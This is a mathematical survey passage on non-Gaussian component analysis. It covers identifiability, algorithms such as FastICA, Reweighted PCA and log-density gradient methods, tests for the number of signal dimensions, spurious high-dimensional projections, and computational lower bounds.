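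Z and W are jointly Gaussian, so every projection onto a direction in their plane is Gaussian. But the Gaussian part contains only W. If we took the largest subspace with a Gaussian projection and discarded it as noise, we would keep the second coordinate but lose the variable that generates it.

Skewness, the standardised third moment, is zero for both Z and W, but it differs between them in nearby directions. Turning the direction from Z towards the second coordinate by 10 degrees raises the skewness of the projection to about 0.73, while the same turn from W raises it to only about 0.015. This is because the average of the product of Z² and the second coordinate is √2, whereas the corresponding average for W is zero.

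*Non-Gaussian Component Analysis using Entropy Methods* (Goyal and Shetty, 2018) avoids the problem by assuming that every one-dimensional projection of the non-Gaussian part differs from a Gaussian in at least one low-order moment, which rules out the parabola. Its algorithm needs such a condition because it searches for Gaussian directions one at a time and could otherwise mistake Z for noise. The uniqueness theorem does not need the condition. Uniqueness holds whenever the non-Gaussian part has no Gaussian projection, and it can also hold when there is one.

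### Between a subspace and separate directions

If the signals fall into mutually independent groups, we can recover a subspace for each group, a case between NGCA and ICA. Theis's *Towards a general independent subspace analysis* calls a group irreducible if no linear change of coordinates splits it into smaller independent groups. It shows that any data with finite covariance can be divided into irreducible non-Gaussian groups and one Gaussian part. The division is unique up to the order of groups of equal size and invertible transformations within each group and within the Gaussian part. The proof first uses NGCA to separate the Gaussian part and then divides what remains.

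For example, mixing the parabola pair with a Laplace source and two Gaussian sources gives a plane for the pair, a line for the Laplace source and a second plane for the Gaussians. If we whiten each group, its sources are determined up to an orthogonal transformation within the group. *Convolution Skew-t Distributions* (2026) uses a later version of the theorem, by Gutch and Theis, to show this for a family of distributions built from independent groups.

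Individual directions can sometimes be recovered without full independence. In *Beyond independent component analysis*, Ribot, Seigal and Zwiernik (2025) study signals that are pairwise mean independent, meaning that knowing the value of one signal does not change the expected value of any other. Two voices in a conversation could satisfy this condition. If one voice is loud, the other is probably quiet, but this doesn't tell us whether the other's value at that instant is positive or negative. Ribot and colleagues prove that, under this condition, the mixing matrix is identifiable in general, up to order and scale.

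Pairwise mean independence does not identify the sources in some non-Gaussian cases. For example, the two coordinates of a point distributed uniformly on a circle are pairwise mean independent, but rotating the circle leaves their joint distribution unchanged, so the original axes cannot be identified. For pairwise mean independent sources with variance 1, the axes are identifiable if at most one source has a third moment of zero, or if the excess kurtoses all differ. The circle meets neither condition, because both third moments are zero and both excess kurtoses are −1.5.

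Pairwise mean independence is also close to the weakest condition that works. Ribot and colleagues show that if even one signal's mean is allowed to depend on one other signal, the cumulants of any single order no longer determine the mixing matrix in general. The parabola pair violates only one of the two requirements. The mean of Z is zero whatever the value of Z² − 1, but Z determines Z² − 1 and therefore its mean.

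The combination of ICA and NGCA that Virta and colleagues study keeps full independence and allows any number of Gaussian sources. The methods compare as follows:

| | ICA | NGCA | ICA and NGCA combined | Independent subspace analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian sources allowed | At most one | Any number | Any number | Any number |
| Dependence among non-Gaussian signals | None | Any | None | Only within groups |
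| Non-Gaussian subspace | Identifiable | Identifiable if its dimension is minimal | Identifiable | Identifiable |
| Directions inside it | Each source's column | None | Each source's column | One subspace per group |
| Axes inside the Gaussian part | Nothing to determine | Not identifiable | Not identifiable | Not identifiable |

ICA algorithms return a full set of directions even when the signals are dependent. Theis ran three of them 100 times on mixtures of one irreducible pair and one separate signal, and none ever recovered the original mixing matrix. Two of the three, JADE and Extended Infomax, did separate the pair from the single signal, but the axes they returned within the pair were not those of the original signals.

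## Algorithms that find the non-Gaussian subspace

The uniqueness theorem shows that the data distribution determines the non-Gaussian subspace, but not how to compute it. Most algorithms start from whitened data, written y here, and compute a quantity whose value is known in every Gaussian direction. Directions where the value differs belong to the non-Gaussian subspace. Each method misses the non-Gaussian signals that also produce the Gaussian value, and these signals differ from method to method.

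### A matrix of fourth moments

After whitening, the covariance is the identity and its eigenvectors tell us nothing. A simple remedy is to weight each data point by its squared length:

K = E[|y|²yyᵀ]

Jean-François Cardoso used this idea for ICA in 1989, in a method now known as fourth-order blind identification.

Suppose that y = Qs, where Q is orthogonal and the sources are independent with variance 1. Then |y|² = |s|², so K = Q·E[|s|²ssᵀ]·Qᵀ. The off-diagonal entries of the middle matrix are zero, because each term in them contains some source to the first power only. The diagonal entry for source j is E[sⱼ⁴] plus the sum of E[sⱼ²]E[sₖ²] over the other p − 1 sources. This equals 3 + kurt(sⱼ) + p − 1, so the columns of Q are eigenvectors of K with eigenvalues

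p + 2 + kurt(sⱼ)

In the four-source example, the eigenvalues are 9 for the Laplace source, 4.8 for the uniform source, and 6 for each Gaussian source. The eigenvectors for 9 and 4.8 are the columns of the two non-Gaussian sources. Every direction in the Gaussian plane is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 6, so the rotation ambiguity appears as a repeated eigenvalue. In a finite sample, the two eigenvalues near 6 differ slightly, so the algorithm returns two specific axes in that plane, but these arise from sampling noise and would change with a new sample.

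The method also works for dependent signals. The Gaussian part has mean zero and is independent of the signals, so the entries of K that link the two are zero, and every Gaussian direction still has eigenvalue p + 2. We can therefore keep the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues differ from p + 2. For the parabola example from the previous section, y = (Z, (Z² − 1)/√2, W), the eigenvalues are 9, 21 and 5. Z and W have different eigenvalues even though each is Gaussian on its own, because points with a large |Z| also have a large second coordinate, and K gives them more weight.

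However, a direction with eigenvalue p + 2 is not necessarily Gaussian. The three-valued source with zero excess kurtosis also has this eigenvalue. If it replaces the uniform source in the four-source mixture, the eigenvalues become 9, 6, 6 and 6, and the method cannot distinguish the three-valued source from the Gaussian ones.

### A vector for every smooth function

The original NGCA algorithm uses a broader range of statistics. Blanchard and colleagues start from a smooth function h of the whitened data and compute the vector

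β(h) = E[y·h(y) − ∇h(y)]

where ∇h is the gradient of h. This vector lies in the non-Gaussian subspace for any smooth h that does not grow too fast.

To see why, take a unit vector v in the Gaussian subspace and let t = v·y. Hold all the coordinates perpendicular to v fixed, so that h becomes a function f(t). The variable t is a standard Gaussian and independent of those coordinates. Its density φ satisfies φ′(t) = −tφ(t), so integration by parts gives

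E[t·f(t)] = −∫f(t)φ′(t)dt = ∫f′(t)φ(t)dt = E[f′(t)]

Averaging over the other coordinates gives v·β(h) = 0. Since β(h) is perpendicular to every Gaussian direction, it lies in the non-Gaussian subspace.

For example, let h(y) = (u·y)³ for a unit vector u. Then β(h) = E[(u·y)³y] − 3u. If the sources are independent and u has weight wⱼ on source j, this works out to

β(h) = w₁³kurt(s₁)a₁ + … + wₚ³kurt(sₚ)aₚ

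where aⱼ is the whitened column of source j. With a weight of ½ on each of the four sources in the running example, β(h) = 0.375a₁ − 0.15a₂. The direction u was partly Gaussian, but β(h) is not.

Each function gives only one vector, and for some functions that vector is zero. The cubic function gives no information about the three-valued source, but h(y) = tanh(u·y), with u pointing along that source, gives a vector of length 0.16. The algorithm therefore combines many functions:

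1. Whiten the data.
2. Choose functions of the form r(ω·y), using FastICA to find promising directions ω.
3. Estimate β for each function from the sample and divide it by an estimate of its sampling error.
4. Apply principal component analysis to the resulting vectors and keep the m main directions, where m is the assumed dimension of the subspace.
5. Multiply these directions by C^(−1/2) to obtain reading directions for the original data.

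The division in step 3 is needed because multiplying h by 100 makes β 100 times longer without adding information. After the division, a vector's length reflects its signal-to-noise ratio.

Blanchard and colleagues prove that the estimation error shrinks at the usual rate of 1/√n for n samples, uniformly over the family of functions. The estimated vectors therefore stay close to the non-Gaussian subspace, but whether they span it depends on the functions chosen.

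Two later methods address the choice of functions and the use of principal component analysis. *A new algorithm of non-Gaussian component analysis with radial kernel functions* (Kawanabe, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2006) presents a method that learns h from the data. It writes h as a weighted sum of bell-shaped functions centred on the data points and chooses the weights that maximise the signal-to-noise ratio of β. It then uses the estimated vectors to adjust the shape of the bells and repeats the process, which makes it slow.

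Diederichs, Juditski and colleagues (2010) point out in *Sparse NonGaussian Component Analysis* that principal component analysis can give very poor results when most of the estimated vectors are noise. They instead combine test functions into a function ψ for which the average of xψ(x) is zero. The average gradient of ψ then lies in the non-Gaussian subspace, even without whitening. For each of many random probe directions, the algorithm finds the combination whose average gradient is closest to the probe. That gradient is near zero if the probe is perpendicular to the subspace.

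The algorithm then fits an ellipsoid around all these vectors and tests the data for normality along its axes. It keeps the axes on which the test rejects normality and uses them to choose better probes in the next round. When signals are dependent, the algorithm can discard part of the signal. In the parabola example, it would drop an axis along Z because Z is Gaussian on its own, although Z belongs to the non-Gaussian subspace.

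### Projection pursuit and FastICA

FastICA is a fast form of projection pursuit, the older approach of searching for directions that score highest on an index such as kurtosis. In its kurtosis version, it starts from a random unit vector u, replaces it with

E[(u·y)³y] − 3u

rescales the result to length 1, and repeats until the direction stops changing, apart from its sign.

This is β(h) for the cubic function above. Other versions of FastICA replace the cube with another function, such as tanh, and their updates are β(h) for that function. With unlimited data, a single update therefore removes the Gaussian part of u completely, even if the signals are dependent.

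For independent sources, each update multiplies the cube of each source's weight by that source's excess kurtosis. If all four weights start at ½, they become about (0.93, −0.37, 0, 0) after one step and (0.9997, 0.03, 0, 0) after two. FastICA therefore converges to the Laplace source. It converges to the uniform source instead if the starting weight on that source is more than about 1.58 times the weight on the Laplace source.

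FastICA can find further sources by repeating the search among directions perpendicular to those already found. After it has found the Laplace and uniform sources, only the Gaussian plane is left. With unlimited data, the update is then zero for every u and cannot be rescaled to length 1. With a finite sample, the update is a small random vector, which FastICA rescales to length 1. The algorithm may then fail to converge, or it may converge to a direction in which the sample happens to look non-Gaussian.

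Such directions are easy to find by chance. In a sample of 1,000 points from a Gaussian, the excess kurtosis typically differs from zero by about 0.15, and a search over many directions can find larger values. A user who asks for p components may get p directions, with no indication of which ones came from noise. This is a risk whenever the number of Gaussian directions is unknown, as it is for language-model activations. Virta and colleagues note that in their model each extraction can also serve as a test of normality, which can be used to decide when to stop.

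They also use a broader index than kurtosis alone:

α·skewness² + (1 − α)·(excess kurtosis)²

where α is between 0 and 1. Setting α to 0.8 makes the index proportional to a standard approximation of negentropy. For any α strictly between 0 and 1, the index can detect a source that has zero skewness or zero excess kurtosis, but not one that has both, such as the three-valued source.

FastICA can also search for all m directions at once while keeping them perpendicular. Virta and colleagues found that this separates the non-Gaussian subspace from the Gaussian one as well as searching for the directions one by one. The simultaneous search is generally better at recovering the individual sources.

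Searching one direction at a time can miss part of the subspace when the signals are dependent. In the parabola example, both skewness and excess kurtosis are largest along the second coordinate. Once we remove that coordinate, every projection of what remains is exactly Gaussian, so no index based on single projections can distinguish Z from W.

### Gradients of the log-density

Sasaki, Niu and Sugiyama (2016), in *Non-Gaussian Component Analysis with Log-Density Gradient Estimation*, avoid choosing test functions altogether. After whitening, the density of the data is p(y) = g(Ty)·N_I(y), where N_I is the standard Gaussian density and the rows of T span the non-Gaussian subspace. Taking logarithms and then gradients gives

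∇log p(y) + y = Tᵀ∇log g(Ty)

The left-hand side, written ν(y), is zero for a standard Gaussian because the gradient of the log-density is −y. In general, ν(y) lies in the non-Gaussian subspace at every data point. In the previous section's example with density e^(−1/2)cosh(x₁)·N_I(x₁, x₂), it is (tanh(x₁), 0).

Integration by parts shows that β(h) = E[h(y)ν(y)], so the original algorithm computes weighted averages of the vectors ν(y), which can cancel if h is chosen badly. Sasaki and colleagues avoid this cancellation by using the matrix E[ννᵀ] instead. If this matrix has eigenvalue zero for some direction v, then v·ν(y) is zero everywhere, and the density splits into a Gaussian along v and an independent remainder. For data with a smooth, positive density, exact gradients would therefore give the whole non-Gaussian subspace.

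In practice we have to estimate the gradients. One could estimate the density first and then differentiate it, but small errors in a density can produce large errors in its gradient. Sasaki and colleagues fit each component of the gradient directly by least squares. If q(y) is an estimate of ∂ⱼlog p(y), its mean squared error is

E[q(y)²] + 2E[∂ⱼq(y)] + constant

where the middle term again comes from integration by parts. The unknown density now appears only through averages, which we can estimate from the sample. The method writes q as a combination of at most 100 fixed functions centred on randomly chosen data points, so the best coefficients have an explicit formula. Cross-validation sets the remaining parameters. The method then averages ννᵀ over the data and keeps the m eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

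Sasaki and colleagues prove that the estimated subspace converges at the rate 1/√n to the subspace that the same fixed functions would give with unlimited data. This limit is the true subspace only if those functions can approximate the gradients well enough.

They tested the method on two non-Gaussian signals and eight Gaussian coordinates, repeating each simulation 50 times. It was more accurate than the algorithms of Blanchard and colleagues and of Kawanabe and colleagues when the signals had two peaks or Laplace distributions, even with fairly small samples. It did poorly on small samples when one or both signals had lighter tails than a Gaussian, but caught up as the sample grew. The original algorithm was the fastest, and that of Kawanabe and colleagues was by far the slowest.

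Sasaki and colleagues also reduced seven real datasets to a few dimensions and trained a classifier on the result. With six dimensions, the error on the "shuttle" dataset was 3.0% for their method, compared with 10.2% for the original NGCA algorithm and 8.5% for principal component analysis. But the directions that are useful for a task are not always the least Gaussian ones, and on the "australian" dataset principal component analysis did slightly better, with an error of 14.2% compared with 15.4% for their method.

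### Reweighted principal component analysis

Tan and Vershynin (2017), in *Polynomial Time and Sample Complexity for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis*, write that none of the earlier NGCA algorithms they reviewed came with a proof that the required time and number of samples grow only polynomially with the dimension. Some of the existing proofs showed convergence only to a subspace related to the true one.

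Their own algorithm, Reweighted PCA, gives less weight to data points far from the origin:

Φ = E[e^(−α|y|²)yyᵀ] / E[e^(−α|y|²)]

where α is a small positive number. Every Gaussian direction has eigenvalue 1/(1 + 2α). As with K, independence removes the entries that link the Gaussian and non-Gaussian parts, so eigenvectors with any other eigenvalue lie in the non-Gaussian subspace.

For very small α, Φ is approximately I − α(K − pI), so it contains the same information as K. Larger values of α bring in higher moments, which are enough to detect the three-valued source:

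| Source in four-dimensional data | Eigenvalue of K | Eigenvalue of Φ at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 9 | 0.36 |
| Uniform | 4.8 | 0.66 |
| Three-valued | 6 | 0.30 |
| Gaussian | 6 | 0.50 |

Φ still fails to detect some dependent signals. Tan and Vershynin give a two-dimensional example in which every point lies on one of the two coordinate axes, chosen at random, and its distance from the origin has the same distribution as the length of a two-dimensional standard Gaussian vector. The resulting cross is not Gaussian. But Φ weights points only by their length, and the cross is symmetric between the two axes, so both eigenvalues equal the Gaussian value for every α. K also fails to detect the cross.

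The algorithm therefore computes a second matrix from pairs of independent data points y and y′:

Ψ = E[e^(−α y·y′)y(y′)ᵀ] / E[e^(−α y·y′)]

Ψ has eigenvalue −α/(1 − α²) in Gaussian directions. For the cross, the fourth moment of y·y′ is 32, compared with 24 for a Gaussian, so for small α the eigenvalues of Ψ differ from the Gaussian value.

The two matrices are enough because data are Gaussian if both their lengths and the products y·y′ have the same distributions as for a standard Gaussian. This follows because the r-th moment of y·y′ equals the sum of the squares of all the r-th-order joint moments of y, and Tan and Vershynin show that, among distributions with the same distribution of lengths, this sum is smallest for the rotationally symmetric one.

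The algorithm has three steps:

1. Estimate Φ and Ψ from the whitened sample.
2. Compare each eigenvalue with its Gaussian value, and keep the eigenvectors for which the difference exceeds a chosen tolerance.
3. If there are none, halve α and try again.

The guarantee assumes that the data are subgaussian, meaning that their tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with some fixed scale. It also depends on r, the lowest order at which a moment of some projection of the signals differs from that of a Gaussian. The number of samples required is polynomial in the dimension, the desired accuracy and the size of that difference, and the polynomial's degree grows linearly with r. With enough samples, the algorithm finds at least one direction with high probability, and every direction it returns is close to the non-Gaussian subspace.

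When only the dimension p grows, a sample of order p³ is enough for Φ if the fourth moment of the signals' length differs from the Gaussian value. If the first difference is in the sixth moment, as for the three-valued source, the bound on the sample size is of order p⁵. For signals like the cross, which require Ψ, the bound is slightly more than p⁷.

The theorem guarantees only one direction because the proof controls the average of the eigenvalues in the non-Gaussian part. If the average differs from the Gaussian value, at least one eigenvalue must differ, but not necessarily all of them. Tan and Vershynin conjecture that the algorithm finds the whole subspace if the signals have no exactly Gaussian projection. They proved this for distributions that stay the same when the sign of any coordinate is flipped, such as uniform distributions on spheres and cubes. In practice, they expect Φ alone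 will usually be enough, since an eigenvalue is unlikely to match the Gaussian value exactly at a randomly chosen α.

One could also remove each direction after finding it and run the algorithm again. According to Goyal and Shetty, the 2018 version of the paper proves that this finds the whole subspace if every non-Gaussian projection is far from Gaussian. But the running time grows exponentially with the dimension of the subspace, partly because errors build up. If an estimated signal direction is slightly wrong, removing it leaves a faint trace of that signal in the remaining data, which is hard to distinguish from Gaussian noise.

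### Removing the Gaussian directions instead

Goyal and Shetty avoid this problem by searching for Gaussian directions and keeping whatever is left. If an estimated Gaussian direction is slightly wrong, removing it only adds a little independent Gaussian noise to the signals. The remaining data still fit the NGCA model exactly, with one fewer Gaussian dimension.

Their algorithm minimises the negentropy of a projection, which is zero only if the projection is Gaussian:

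1. Add a small amount of Gaussian noise to the whitened data, which makes the densities smooth.
2. Start from a random unit vector u, estimate the negentropy of u·y from a histogram, and take small steps in the direction that reduces it most.
3. If the search reaches a point where both the negentropy and its gradient are close to zero, save u and project the data onto the directions perpendicular to it.
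4. Repeat until the search fails, then return the subspace perpendicular to all the saved directions.

Goyal and Shetty prove that this search cannot get stuck at a local minimum as long as u has some Gaussian part. Turning u towards its Gaussian part replaces some of the signal in the projection with independent Gaussian noise. By the logarithmic Sobolev inequality, this reduces the negentropy at a rate of at least twice its current value. So if the gradient is close to zero, the negentropy must be small too. A random starting vector almost always has a large enough Gaussian part, and the steps do not reduce it.

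To find the whole subspace, the algorithm relies on the moment condition from the previous section, with a fixed minimum difference in at least one of the first r moments. Goyal and Shetty also assume that the signals are subgaussian. Every non-Gaussian direction then has a negentropy above a known threshold. Once no Gaussian directions remain, the search cannot find a direction with negentropy below this threshold, and the algorithm stops. It therefore also finds the subspace's dimension, which the methods based on β and on log-density gradients need as an input.

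If r and the scale of the tails are fixed, the running time and number of samples are polynomial in the dimension p and in 1/ε, where ε is the allowed error in the subspace. But the bound on the number of steps contains the factor p^(48r + 9)/ε^(16r), which is p²⁰¹/ε⁶⁴ when r = 4. This is a proven upper bound, and the actual number of steps may be far smaller, but neither Goyal and Shetty nor Tan and Vershynin report experiments.

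Neither guarantee covers the four-source example, because the Laplace distribution has heavier tails than any Gaussian. Tan and Vershynin note that Φ still exists for such data and has a non-Gaussian eigenvalue. Goyal and Shetty suggest that reweighting the data could extend their method to heavy tails, but they do not work this out.

They sketch another way to find the whole subspace, suggested by an anonymous reviewer, using joint cumulants. These extend the fourth cumulant to other orders and to several variables. Every joint cumulant of order 3 or more is zero if it involves a Gaussian coordinate that is independent of the rest. We can arrange all the joint cumulants of orders 3 to r in a tall matrix M with one column for each coordinate of y. Then Mu = 0 for every Gaussian direction u. If every non-Gaussian projection has a non-zero cumulant of order between 3 and r, no non-Gaussian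 direction satisfies this equation. The eigenvectors of MᵀM with non-zero eigenvalues then span the non-Gaussian subspace.

With r = 4, the four-source example gives eigenvalues of 9, 1.44, 0 and 0, the squares of the excess kurtoses. The method also detects the cross, which K misses because it adds a cumulant of 1 to another of −1. M keeps these cumulants in separate rows, and both eigenvalues of MᵀM are 4. The parabola example gives eigenvalues of 10, 4 and 0 from the third-order cumulants alone. The three-valued source requires r = 6 because all its cumulants of orders 3 to 5 are zero.

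Goyal and Shetty say this method is arguably more complex than their own but might be simpler to analyse and have similar guarantees. They do not work out how sampling errors affect it. In 100 dimensions there are about 4.4 million different fourth-order cumulants, each with its own sampling error.

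## Counting non-Gaussian directions: tests, samples and computation

With unlimited data, we could count the non-Gaussian directions by counting the eigenvalues that differ from the Gaussian value. In a finite sample every eigenvalue differs from it, so we need a rule for deciding which differences are too large to be due to chance. Many of the algorithms also need this count as an input.

### Calibrating on Gaussian data

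Theis and colleagues propose a rule for counting non-Gaussian directions with the original NGCA algorithm, which ends with a principal component analysis of many estimated vectors. Non-Gaussian directions should have larger eigenvalues in that analysis than Gaussian ones. To find how large an eigenvalue can get by chance, they run the whole algorithm many times on simulated, purely Gaussian data of the same dimension and record the largest eigenvalue from each run. They use the 95th percentile of these values as a threshold. The estimated number of non-Gaussian directions is the number of eigenvalues from the real data that exceed it.

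The threshold comes from the largest eigenvalue of each run, so purely Gaussian data produce a false direction about 5% of the time, however many directions there are. The simulated sample should be the same size as the real one, because chance eigenvalues shrink as the sample grows.

Over 100 runs with seven simulated mixtures, the estimate was correct in 99% of the runs and off by one in the rest. These mixtures fit the model exactly, but Theis and colleagues warn that real data often fit it only approximately, which can leave the dimension poorly defined.

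### Testing for a specific number of signals

Klaus Nordhausen and colleagues developed a formal test in 2017. Radojičić and Nordhausen (2020), in *Non-Gaussian Component Analysis: Testing the Dimension of the Signal Subspace*, describe and extend it. The null hypothesis is that there are exactly k non-Gaussian directions. The test uses the fourth-moment matrix K from the previous section, divided by p + 2 so that Gaussian directions have eigenvalue 1. The statistic is

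Tₖ = n·Σ(dᵢ − 1)²

where the sum runs over the p − k eigenvalues dᵢ closest to 1.

If k is too small, the sum includes at least one signal eigenvalue, and Tₖ grows in proportion to n. If k is correct, then for large n the distribution of (p + 2)²Tₖ is close to that of

2σQ₁ + (2σ + 4(p − k))Q₂

Here σ is 8 plus the variance of the squared length of a whitened data point. Q₁ and Q₂ are independent chi-squared variables. Q₁ is the sum of (p − k − 1)(p − k + 2)/2 squared independent standard Gaussians, and Q₂ is a single squared standard Gaussian. If k is too large, the test's sum leaves out the Gaussian eigenvalues furthest from 1, so the test rarely rejects.

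In the four-source example, the scaled eigenvalues are 1.5, 0.8, 1 and 1, and σ is 17.8. Suppose we have 1,000 data points. For k = 1, the uniform source's eigenvalue of 0.8 alone contributes about 36 × 1,000 × 0.04 = 1,440 to the scaled statistic. The 5% critical value is about 475, so the test rejects k = 1. For k = 2, only the two Gaussian eigenvalues remain. The statistic averages about 115 and the critical value is about 300, so the test usually accepts k = 2, the correct number.

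The published conditions exclude this example because they don't allow any combination of the signals to have zero excess kurtosis. But the test only requires every signal eigenvalue to differ from 1, which is true here.

### Simulated error rates

The limiting distribution depends on high moments, so it may be accurate only in very large samples. For smaller ones, Nordhausen and colleagues use a bootstrap, which estimates the distribution of the statistic from artificial datasets that satisfy the null hypothesis:

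1. Split the data into k estimated signals and p − k estimated noise coordinates.
2. Draw signal values from the data with replacement, and replace the noise with fresh Gaussian values.
3. Mix the two parts back together and recompute the statistic.
4. Repeat this many times. The p-value is roughly the share of artificial datasets whose statistic is at least as large as the real one.

Radojičić and Nordhausen extend the bootstrap to other pairs of matrices. One can replace the covariance and K with two robust versions of the covariance that give distant points less weight. The eigenvalue of a Gaussian direction is then unknown, so the test finds the p − k eigenvalues that lie closest together and measures their spread. This works if the Gaussian directions outnumber any group of signals that share an eigenvalue.

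They simulated six-dimensional data with three signals and three Gaussian sources. In the first model, two of the signals depend on each other. In the second, the signals are independent but one has zero excess kurtosis. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 simulations in which the bootstrap test, at the 5% level, rejected each number of signals:

| Model | Matrices | Sample size | Two signals (false) | Three signals (true) | Four signals (false) |
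|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent signals | Covariance and K | 500 | 36.3 | 3.5 | 1.6 |
| Dependent signals | Covariance and K | 4,000 | 98.6 | 5.7 | 1.2 |
| Dependent signals | Robust pair | 500 | 95.4 | 6.1 | 1.7 |
| Dependent signals | Robust pair | 4,000 | 100 | 5.5 | 1.3 |
| One signal with zero excess kurtosis | Covariance and K | 500 | 7.6 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| One signal with zero excess kurtosis | Covariance and K | 4,000 | 6.4 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
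| One signal with zero excess kurtosis | Robust pair | 500 | 93.8 | 10.7 | 9.5 |
| One signal with zero excess kurtosis | Robust pair | 4,000 | 100 | 5.2 | 2.1 |

The fourth-moment test misses the signal with zero excess kurtosis at every sample size, while the robust pair detects it. The robust pair is also less sensitive to outliers. When Radojičić and Nordhausen shifted 0.5% of the 1,000 data points in a sample from the first model, the rate at which the fourth-moment test rejected the hypothesis of two signals fell from 55% to 18%. The robust pair still rejected that hypothesis every time.

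One can estimate the dimension by lowering k from p − 2 until the test rejects, then taking the last accepted value. With thousands of dimensions, testing the middle of the remaining range each time is faster and takes about a dozen steps. At a fixed 5% level, the test rejects the true value about 5% of the time even in huge samples, so the level must shrink as the sample grows for the estimate to converge.

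Accepting the hypothesis that the remaining directions are Gaussian doesn't establish that they are. If the supposed noise in a real dataset is slightly non-Gaussian, larger samples can reveal more non-Gaussian directions, so the count depends partly on sample size.

### Non-Gaussian projections of Gaussian data

High-dimensional data contain so many directions that some look non-Gaussian by chance. Bickel, Kur and Nadler (2018) studied the extent of this problem in *Projection pursuit in high dimensions*. *Projection Pursuit with Applications to scRNA Sequencing Data* (2019) restates their theorem for purely Gaussian data when the number of dimensions grows much faster than the number of points. In that case, for any distribution with mean zero, there are directions along which the projected sample converges to that distribution.

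Suppose 1,000 Gaussian points in 10,000 dimensions are each labeled +1 or −1 arbitrarily. A vector u for which u·x equals the label of every point x has to satisfy 1,000 equations in 10,000 unknowns, so there are many solutions. The shortest has squared length of about 1,000/9,000 = 0.11. Adding a suitable vector perpendicular to all the data points brings its length up to 1 without changing any projection. Every point then lies at exactly +1 or −1 along this direction, so the sample looks like two perfectly separated clusters, although its distribution has none.

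When the numbers of points and dimensions are comparable, the possible projections are more limited. *High-Dimensional Projection Pursuit* (Zhou and Montanari, 2022) studied this case. According to *Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I* (2026), that work and the work of Bickel and colleagues showed that Gaussian data still have non-Gaussian projections, all within a bounded distance of a Gaussian. This distance is roughly the root-mean-square distance the projected points would have to move to become Gaussian. With many more points than dimensions, every projection of Gaussian data looks Gaussian by this measure.

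But kurtosis can still mislead, because a single point can dominate a fourth moment. If u points towards one of 100,000 Gaussian points in 1,000 dimensions, that point's projection onto u equals its length, which is about √1,000 ≈ 32. The fourth power of this length is about a million, which adds about 10 to the fourth moment when averaged over the sample. The projected sample therefore has an excess kurtosis of about 10, more than three times that of a Laplace source. Without that point, the excess kurtosis is about zero.

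The matrix K averages over more of the data, but it also performs poorly at this sample size. Random matrix theory implies that its Gaussian eigenvalues spread about 2.8p/√n (here about 9) on either side of p + 2. A Laplace source moves its eigenvalue by only 3, so that eigenvalue can't be distinguished from the Gaussian ones. A source starts to stand out when the absolute value of its excess kurtosis exceeds about 1.4p/√n, so n must be of order p² rather than p.

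The calibration of Theis and colleagues accounts for these effects, because a search of simulated Gaussian data can find a spurious direction just as easily. Another safeguard is to search one half of the data and check the result in the other. If the data are Gaussian, a direction chosen from the first half will look Gaussian in the second, apart from ordinary sampling error.

### Sources too close to Gaussian

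The opposite error is to miss a source that is non-Gaussian. Even in a known direction, the standard error of the excess kurtosis from n points is about √(24/n). An equal mixture of 100 Laplace sources has excess kurtosis 0.03, so it takes about 107,000 points to put that value two standard errors from zero.

*Quantifying identifiability in independent component analysis* (Sokol, Maathuis and Falkeborg, 2014) studies how near-Gaussian sources affect estimates of the mixing matrix. In its model, each value of a source comes from a Gaussian with probability 1 − β and from another distribution with probability β. The contamination β can shrink as the sample grows.

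For any β above zero, the sources are non-Gaussian (with a suitable choice of the other distribution) and the mixing matrix A is identifiable up to order and sign. Sokol and colleagues prove that if β shrinks faster than 1/√n, then in large samples the data fit a different matrix B with the same covariance, BBᵀ = AAᵀ, as well as they fit A, as measured by the largest gap between the distribution functions. This is because replacing A with B changes the distribution function by at most a constant multiple of β, while the sampling error is about 1/√n. With 10,000 points, the threshold is on the order of 1% contamination, or 100 values of each source.

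If β shrinks more slowly than 1/√n, one can distinguish the two matrices under some further conditions, but may need a very large sample. Sokol and colleagues simulated two sources with exponential contamination, using two matrices that correspond to opposite directions of cause and effect. With 50,000 points, 6.7% contamination was enough to tell the matrices apart, but the results were less clear between about 0.4% and 4%.

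Their theorem is about estimating the mixing matrix when all sources have the same contaminated distribution, so it doesn't directly give the chance of missing one source among many. The measure of difference it uses also gives little weight to rare extreme values. If the contamination produces a value 50 standard deviations from a source's mean, that one value is enough to show that the source is not Gaussian.

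### The cost of finding one hidden direction

Even when the sample contains enough information, finding the direction may take too much computation. Computer scientists study this using a simple version of NGCA. The data come from one of two distributions in p dimensions, and the task is to decide which:

- a standard Gaussian in every direction;
- a distribution A along one random, unknown direction v, and an independent standard Gaussian in all perpendicular directions.

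The first m moments of A equal those of a standard Gaussian. (Here m is the number of moments, not the dimension of a subspace.) Whitening makes the first two moments match, and the third also matches if the source is symmetric, as a uniform source is.

Under mild conditions, a sample whose size is of order p contains enough information to solve the task. One method is to cover the sphere with a fine grid of directions and test the projection along each. But the grid grows exponentially with p, and for p = 100, even a grid of 2^p directions would contain about 10³⁰.

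Most of the practical methods in the previous section use averages over the data, and the statistical query model describes such algorithms. In this model, the algorithm specifies a function with values between −1 and 1 and receives only the function's average over the distribution, with an error of up to τ, rather than individual data points. An ordinary algorithm can obtain such an answer by averaging the function over about 1/τ² samples.

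Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2025), in *PTF Testing Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis*, restate the main bound for this model. Unless the algorithm makes exponentially many queries, at least one query needs an accuracy that corresponds to about

p^((m+1)(1/2 − c))/χ²

samples, where c is any small positive constant and χ² measures how far A is from a Gaussian. For large p, the required sample therefore grows roughly as p^((m+1)/2).

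The exponent arises because two random directions u and v in p dimensions are nearly orthogonal, typically with a dot product of magnitude about 1/√p. Since the first m moments of A match a Gaussian's, the overlap between the distributions with hidden directions u and v is at most |u·v|^(m+1) times χ², which is typically about p^(−(m+1)/2) times χ². A query sensitive to one hidden direction therefore gives almost no information about most others.

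The three-valued variable with zero excess kurtosis makes a good test case, because its first five moments match. A four-valued variable can match seven, if it equals ±0.742 with probability 0.454 each and ±2.334 with probability 0.046 each. We blur both with a little Gaussian noise and rescale them to variance 1, which keeps the matching moments and makes χ² finite. For p = 1,000, ignoring constants and c:

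| Hidden source | Matching moments | Samples, p^((m+1)/2) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 3 | 10⁶ |
| Three values, blurred | 5 | 10⁹ |
| Four values, blurred | 7 | 10¹² |

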